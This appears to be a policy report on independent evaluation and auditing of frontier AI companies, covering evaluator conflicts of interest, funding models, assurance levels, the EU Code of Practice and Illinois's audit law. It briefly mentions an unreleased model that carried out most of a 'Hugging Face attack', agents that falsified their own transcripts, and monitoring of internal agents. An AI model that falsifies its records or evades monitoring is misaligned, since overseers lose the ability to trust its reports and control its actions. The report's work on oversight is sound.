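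Anthropic, OpenAI's largest rival, also has a stake in Goodfire. It took part in a $50 million funding round in April 2025, when Dario Amodei called interpretability one of the best bets for making AI understandable, according to SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025). Anthropic reportedly invested $1 million, which is too little to give it much influence. Still, Goodfire assesses OpenAI while having a competitor as a shareholder, and OpenAI might have become its owner.

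These ties would be more worrying if Goodfire worked mainly for the public. It works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who want to find faults in their models, and if OpenAI is paying for that work, Goodfire has little reason to flatter it. But readers may see Goodfire on a list of four "independent assessors" and wrongly assume that it does the same job as Apollo or METR.

### What the September letter requires

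On 18 September 2026, the day Anthropic announced its deal with Accenture, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter asking that embedded evaluators be "meaningfully independent". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI. The letter sets three minimum conditions, which The Straits Times quotes.

| Condition | Accenture at Anthropic | METR | Goodfire at OpenAI |
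|---|---|---|---|
| No frontier AI company owns or governs the evaluator | Appears to pass | Appears to pass | Probably passes, although Anthropic owns a small stake |
| The evaluator has no other significant commercial business with frontier AI companies | Fails | Appears to pass | Doubtful, because it wants to sell its technology to several developers |
| The evaluator accepts no payment or other reward that depends on its findings | No sign of a breach; detailed terms unknown | Passes on fees; free credits are a grey area | Unknown |

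Accenture fails because of the joint business group and the 30,000 staff. Anthropic can pay it a fixed fee, because the third condition rules out only rewards that depend on the findings. The letter's word "significant" is open to some interpretation, but a partnership of that size counts as significant. Accenture would have the same difficulty at OpenAI.

METR does best on these conditions, but they don't cover donors, friendships or future jobs, which are what its critics complain about. They also don't stop a developer from ending an evaluator's access after an unwelcome report. If a company quietly gave METR fewer credits because of such a report, the credits would in fact depend on the findings, though METR might struggle to prove it.

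### An experiment with pollution auditors

Some of the best evidence on whether such rules change what auditors report comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories with a high potential to pollute had to have an environmental audit every year, and each one chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system on 473 factories over two years. They left about half of the factories under the old rules. For the rest, chosen at random, they made several changes:

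- The factory no longer chose its auditor, who came by random assignment.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Other engineers went back to a random sample of factories and repeated the auditor's measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, when the true share was 59%. Many auditors reported readings just below the limit, which suggests that they chose the number to suit the client. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. Their more honest reports also led the factories they audited to pollute less.

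Duflo and colleagues introduced the measures together, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from paying auditors out of a pool. An auditor with a guaranteed fee might still write down a convenient number to save a trip, unless she expects someone to check. Repeat measurements could account for most of the improvement. An AI company that paid its evaluators through a pool, but still chose them and had nobody check their work, would have copied only one part of the Gujarat system and shouldn't expect the full effect.

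The lesson about motives probably carries over to AI, since a consultancy that wants another contract is in much the same position as a pollution auditor. The method is harder to copy. An engineer can remeasure a chimney's emissions and compare the result with a legal limit, but two competent teams may disagree about whether a model is scheming, and there is no limit to compare their answers with. Gujarat also had hundreds of factories and many auditors who could do roughly the same job, while there are only a few frontier developers, and Apollo couldn't simply take over an assignment designed for SecureBio.

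In some cases, a second team could check an evaluator's work by rerunning a random sample of the tests or reading a random sample of the transcripts the evaluator had classified as harmless. Like the random messages METR and Redwood traced in the Hugging Face investigation, such a sample could expose gaps without anyone repeating the whole assessment.

### Where the money could come from

Koivula and Tlaie proposed a pooled fund in July 2025 that would choose and pay evaluators. Each leading developer would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution they estimated at about $10 million to $50 million a year. An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society, and would decide which evaluators were qualified. An evaluator that worked with a single developer would have to rotate after a set period, and evaluators would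 have a protected way to report interference.

The contributions would be affordable, because Anthropic's planned $1 billion over five years comes to $200 million a year, four times the top of that range. Anthropic's argument from urgency is also weaker than it looks, because companies have paid for safety research through an intermediary before. The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund, which Koivula and Tlaie suggest expanding, originally had an independent manager, the Meridian Institute. Setting up a fund for confidential evaluations would take longer than signing a contract with Accenture, but Anthropic could have set a date for switching to such a fund.

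| Source of money or method | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Direct payment by the developer | Quick, and can pay for large teams | The developer can reward or punish the evaluator |
| Pooled industry fund | No single developer controls the evaluator's income | Developers may still influence the fund together |
| Government | The evaluator needs no money from the industry | Budgets and priorities change with politics |
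| Philanthropy | Already exists and can pay for unpopular work | Unpredictable, and donors may have stakes or strong views |
| Assigned auditors, with any source of money | The developer can't pick a lenient evaluator | Someone needs the authority to assign them, and enough qualified evaluators |

A funding pool run by the companies could still be biased toward the industry as a whole. Satya Nadella of Microsoft has warned that a handful of entities should not control oversight, and that warning applies to funds as well as evaluators.

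Public funding doesn't guarantee evaluators access to models. UK AISI doesn't need fees from Anthropic, yet the company reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 from it before release. According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, this was the first time Anthropic had excluded the institute from pre-release testing. Anthropic may have had a good reason, but a government evaluator that needs a developer's permission to test its models is not fully independent of that developer.

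Anthropic's proposal for regulation, published in June 2026, favours pooled or state funding in the long term, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. But The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that developers would have to hire at least one independent evaluator themselves. If developers choose their evaluators, the evaluators will still have an incentive to please them, whoever pays. Random assignment removed that incentive in Gujarat.

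Andrew Freedman, who leads the policy non-profit Fathom, wants governments to license the evaluators. He told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators who rely on AI companies for revenue might "start rubber-stamping stuff". If evaluators could lose their licences for careless reports, they would have a reason to be rigorous even when doing so might displease a client.

### Too few people

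Assigning evaluators works only if several can do the job, and the field is still very small. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, so the six people it sent to Anthropic are more than 12% of the organisation. Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests models on industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and raised $40 million. Kevin Werbach, who directs an AI accountability centre at the Wharton School, told CNBC that the ecosystem is "not robust enough right now".

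Accenture has about 799,000 people, but only a small fraction could examine a frontier model's training. It is unclear how many will work at Anthropic. Accenture's size helps with recruitment, and Marc Warner, who runs Faculty, says Accenture makes it possible to do the work at a scale that could influence the industry.

METR's $71 million in commitments allows it to grow, but it is not annual income. Protos doubles the figure to get $142 million a year, which assumes that donors will keep promising money at the same rate. If each employee cost $500,000 a year, including computing and overheads, $71 million would support 50 people for a little under three years. A reserve like that would let METR survive if a developer ended their relationship, but it would not get METR back into the developer's offices.

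## What do laws require, and how far are today's reviews from an audit?

An audit that holds a company to account needs a standard, enough evidence to judge the company against it, an independent assessor, and a consequence if the company fails. A restaurant hygiene inspection has all of these. The inspector applies a published code, looks in the fridges, doesn't work for the restaurant and can have the kitchen closed.

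Outside reviewers at METR assessed Anthropic's risk reports, and in the later reviews they had a good deal of evidence. But they mostly judged whether Anthropic's arguments were convincing, which is a looser test than compliance with a code, and Anthropic faced no penalty when the arguments fell short. Lawmakers in the EU and Illinois have begun to provide some of what these reviews lacked.

### Four levels of assurance

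The amount of evidence an auditor needs depends on what they have to rule out. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence readers can have in an audit's conclusions. They differ from the three Access Levels, which describe only what an evaluator gets to work with.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can catch | What can escape |
|---|---|---|---|
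| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; prompts and outputs from several versions of one system; some internal documents and interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in the documents | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some model internals; samples of training logs and data; records of computing power and decisions; staff from several departments | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; policies that staff don't follow | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; secret training runs |
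| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, relevant staff and internal messages about safety | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of cheating |

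If a developer claims that it never runs its internal agents without a monitor, an AAL-1 auditor would read the policy and ask the staff. An AAL-2 auditor would check a sample of the logs. Only AAL-3 and AAL-4 are designed for a company that might be lying. An AAL-3 auditor would have been following the logs for years, and an AAL-4 auditor would also verify that nobody had altered them.

Even an honest company can pass a narrow audit and still be dangerous. Brundage and colleagues use the term *abstraction error* for an auditor drawing a wrong conclusion about the whole company from a correct finding about one part. A company may submit its best-behaved model while running a riskier one internally. It may relax a filter the week after the auditor leaves, or protect its public product well but leave its model weights poorly secured. A clean audit of GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, would have revealed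 little about the unreleased model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues placed the best existing practice at AAL-1. They recommended that level as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in it, and that AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027.

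The arrangements from autumn 2026 go beyond AAL-1 in some respects. Apollo's four months at OpenAI, with access to checkpoints, code and training results, look a lot like AAL-2. But an AAL-2 auditor would examine the company's practices more broadly and interview people in safety, security, policy and product teams. Apollo is studying only one kind of misbehaviour, and OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can talk to. METR's team at Anthropic may be closer to AAL-2, though too few of its terms are public to tell.

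Even with better access, auditors would lack an agreed standard to audit against. Brundage and colleagues write that frontier AI has no auditing criteria that are universally accepted or detailed enough. For now, an auditor would have to rely heavily on the company's own safety framework.

### The EU's external evaluators

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose AI (GPAI) models pose "systemic risk", which in practice means the most advanced models. A company can show it meets these duties by following the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). Signing the Code is voluntary, and the Act itself accepts internal or external testing, so a company that doesn't sign could try to comply using only internal testing.

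Signatories to the Code must have qualified, independent external evaluators test a model as part of the full risk assessment before it goes on the market. The evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience testing models and proper information security, and they must agree to protect commercial secrets. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations.

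The first of two exceptions covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing reference model. The company must foresee no materially different route to harm, the new model must score at most negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks, and the company must know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk. A flagship model that is better at hacking than its predecessors should fail this test, while a cheaper and weaker version could pass.

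That seems sensible, except that the reference model need not have had any testing from outside the company. It can be any model that was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025, as long as the company knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

The other exception is for a company that looks for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The company has to search early, for example through a public call that stays open for 20 business days, and then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model is safe enough. Some exception of this kind is necessary while evaluators are scarce, but it could reward a company for offering bad terms. If every good evaluator declines because the company insists on controlling publication, the company may be able to claim that its search failed.

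The qualifications the Code lists for evaluators do not cover fees or shareholdings. In June 2026 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these rules, invited experts to an online workshop on independence and qualifications (European Commission, *Call for participants*, 2026). The workshop was tentatively scheduled for 15 July, and it is unclear what came of it.

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, but models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Companies report their risk assessments to the AI Office and decide for themselves whether the risk is acceptable. If the Commission disagrees, it can demand information or access to the model, or have the model recalled. It may also appoint its own independent experts to evaluate a model, so it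 doesn't have to rely on people the company picked.

The EU can therefore impose a serious consequence, but the outside review the Code requires is a test of a model, which is narrower than an audit of a company.

### Illinois's annual audit

Illinois has gone further with its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, the act requires every "large frontier developer" to hire an independent auditor each year. These are developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliates. A company that meets the definition later has 90 days to comply.

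The auditor checks compliance with one section of the Act, which requires the developer to publish a safety framework, follow it and make no materially misleading statements about it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including danger thresholds, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of internal use, but the developer sets the thresholds. The Act may also encourage vague promises, because a company that promises to monitor its agents "where appropriate" would be hard to fault, while one that promises to monitor all of them could fail the audit over a single gap.

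The Act's rules on who may do the audit are fairly loose. It creates no licence for auditors, but they must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier AI safety. The developer can choose and pay its auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other.

Anthropic's small stake in Goodfire would probably prevent Goodfire from auditing Anthropic. Accenture, Anthropic's business partner, is a harder case, because the Act doesn't define "financial interest" and Anthropic could argue that the term means ownership.

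Auditors get "all materials reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of the documents the developer has published. The developer may make auditors work on its premises and may restrict their note-taking. The Act doesn't mention interviews with staff or access to the models, so an auditor who wants either may have to negotiate for it.

The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations, recommend improvements and assess the developer's internal controls. It must also disclose conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. The Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

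The developer makes the redactions. It can remove trade secrets and material that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and it must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can. The two state bodies can also request access to the report, but under the Act this too is "with redactions", so the officials who enforce the law might see no more than the public does. A separate clause exempts unredacted audit reports from freedom of information requests, so the drafters presumably expected the state to obtain one occasionally.

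The Act does not require a developer to fix what the auditor finds. The attorney general can sue a company for not following its own framework, and could use the audit report to decide what to investigate. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.01% of revenue.

The same limits apply to a developer that skips the audit. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that an AAL-1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. A developer that skipped its first audit might therefore pay no more in penalties than a thorough audit would have cost. Companies will probably comply anyway, because refusing would look terrible and the penalty rises. But the fines alone give them little reason to pay for a good audit when a cheap one would be enough.

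The Act also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, and it is debatable whether the Hugging Face attack would have counted. Most of the definition concerns death, injury or catastrophic damage. The remaining part covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified their own transcripts, but only in small experiments.

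### California, New York and Washington

California's SB 53, the transparency law that protects some whistleblowers, is already in force, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both require large developers to disclose much of the same information as the Illinois law, but neither requires an audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours in New York and Illinois, and within 15 days in California.

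Under SB 53, a large developer has to summarise how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model. A developer that involved none can lawfully say so. The public learns something from this disclosure, but the developer has no duty to involve outside evaluators more next time.

| Rule | Who must comply | Start | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Companies that sign, for models with systemic risk | Commission enforcement from August 2026 | Independent testing before launch, with two exceptions |
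| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Audits from January 2028 | Annual independent audit |
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | January 2026 | No audit; must disclose how far outsiders were involved |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | January 2027 | No audit |

The 2025 versions of two other California bills covered certifiers and auditors. SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and certification would have given a developer a defence in some lawsuits. This defence could be a better incentive than a small fine, but it would also make a lenient certifier very valuable to developers. AB 1405 would have made AI auditors enrol with the state before doing audits required by state law, and let people report auditors for misconduct. Illinois has no such register, so a careless auditor could move from one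 client to the next without the state keeping track.

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so a signatory that ignores its pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator breaks no law. A signatory can also keep the pledge without being audited, since someone who only tests a model for two weeks counts as an evaluator. The accord's advantage is speed. OpenAI cited it when announcing its embedded assessments, more than a year before Illinois will require anything similar.

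The FRONTIER Act is still a bill in Congress, so it isn't binding. If Congress passes a federal law, Illinois can let developers follow it instead of the state's own Act, but only if the federal rules are at least as strict on incident reporting and require substantially equivalent independent audits. Congress could also override the state laws altogether, in which case Illinois's conditions would no longer apply.

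### Inspectors with a right of entry

Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators to bank examiners, and Charnock and colleagues cite US law on nuclear and bank inspection as precedents for evaluators working on site. The comparison is mainly useful for showing what AI evaluators lack.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations inspectors at nuclear power plants. A plant's owner must give them office space and the same immediate access as regular employees, subject to the usual safety and security checks. Staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. Examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) may look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath.

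| | Nuclear plants | National banks | Illinois auditors from 2028 | Embedded AI evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right of entry | By law, including unannounced inspections | By law | The developer must hire an auditor and provide necessary materials | By agreement with the developer |
| Employer | The NRC | The OCC | A third party that the developer chooses | An organisation that the developer accepts |
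| Power to compel correction | The NRC can order changes or suspend a licence | The OCC can order a bank to stop unsafe practices | None; the attorney general can seek fines | None |
| Who sees the findings | Mostly public | Confidential | The public sees a redacted report | Depends on the agreement |

METR's staff at Anthropic have employee-level access, which is roughly what a resident nuclear inspector has. The biggest difference is who can require a repair. When an inspector finds a faulty safety pump, the NRC can keep the reactor shut until the owner repairs it, whereas Anthropic itself decides whether to repair a faulty monitor that METR finds, and whether METR stays.

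Nuclear plant operators and banks pay for much of their own supervision through fees, but the fees go to the agency, and the companies can't replace an inspector they dislike. An AI company could pay for oversight in the same way without controlling it.

Banking also shows that accountability can be strong even when the public knows very little. Examiners can force a bank to change without its depositors ever hearing about it. METR can tell the public much more about what it finds, but it has little power to make an AI company change.

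An inspector's findings matter partly because the company needs permission to operate. From January 2027, Illinois will bar large developers from developing or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and pay a fee. But the statement covers ownership, addresses and contact details, so a developer could still file one after a very poor audit.

Charnock and colleagues think that as embedded assessments mature, evaluators should, as a last resort, take particularly serious or unresolved problems beyond the company's board to a government body. They don't propose giving evaluators an inspector's powers now. Going to a government body would help only if it could order the company to act.

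### Should audits be mandatory?

The audit requirement was the contentious part of SB 315 for some industry groups, according to Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill*. One reason to hesitate is that the science is immature. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that the field lacks a stable scientific consensus and that most AI risk management standards were written for narrower systems. An auditor can't certify that a model isn't scheming if experts can't agree on how to tell.

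But much of what an auditor would check doesn't depend on that science. The auditor would check whether the company ran the tests it promised, who approved the release, whether they had read the results, and whether the monitor was on. Brundage and colleagues give an example of an AAL-2 conclusion in which the auditor has reproduced the company's internal tests and confirmed that it followed its own release procedure. An accountant could understand most of that. A law could start with these checks and add harder ones as the tests improve.

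A company could pass such an audit with a dangerous model, and the public might take the result as proof that the model is safe. Financial auditors have long had this problem. Many people believe a clean audit guarantees there was no fraud, but auditors promise much less, and Enron and Wirecard both collapsed despite having auditors. An AI company would advertise that it had been "independently audited", and few customers would ask at what level.

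Brundage and colleagues propose that every report state its scope and level of assurance, and that its conclusions expire when the model or its safeguards change materially. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors can when they don't get the evidence they need. The Illinois Act helps by requiring auditors to describe their methods and the information they reviewed. It doesn't require a level of assurance or an expiry date, so a company could still advertise its 2028 audit after replacing every model the auditor examined.

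The most serious objection to the Illinois law is that its audits could give false assurance, because the developer writes most of the standard it is audited against and can choose an undemanding auditor. This objection is much weaker against audits in general. Legislators could fix much of the problem by setting minimum contents for the framework and letting the state see the full report.

There are also very few people who can do the work. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) found that few organisations could conduct rigorous, secure assessments. If ten developers each needed an audit every year, and each audit took eight people six months, the audits would require 40 person-years annually, enough to occupy most of METR's staff.

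A legal duty would give firms a reason to hire and train auditors, and Illinois has allowed them about 18 months from the signing of the law. Not all auditors need to be AI researchers. A large accounting or security firm could examine the records and controls, then subcontract the model testing to specialists. This seems workable, although the first few audits may well be poor. The shortage of auditors is a good reason to phase in the requirement, starting with the companies whose models pose the greatest risk.

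The cost of an audit is a problem for small companies, but Illinois has mostly avoided it. A $1 million audit would take 20% of the revenue of a start-up that earns $5 million, but at most 0.2% of the revenue of any company above the $500 million threshold. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* points out that several of the Act's more onerous requirements apply only to these large developers.

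The objection is stronger in the EU, where the AI Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois figure. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to update the threshold. The Code also lets smaller companies comply in simpler ways and ask the AI Office for help with external evaluation.

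Illinois's revenue threshold creates a different gap. A laboratory with billions from investors but almost no revenue could train one of the world's most capable models without having to undergo an audit. It would still have to report serious incidents and, if it released the model, publish some basic facts about it. A threshold that also counted spending on training would close the gap without burdening ordinary start-ups.
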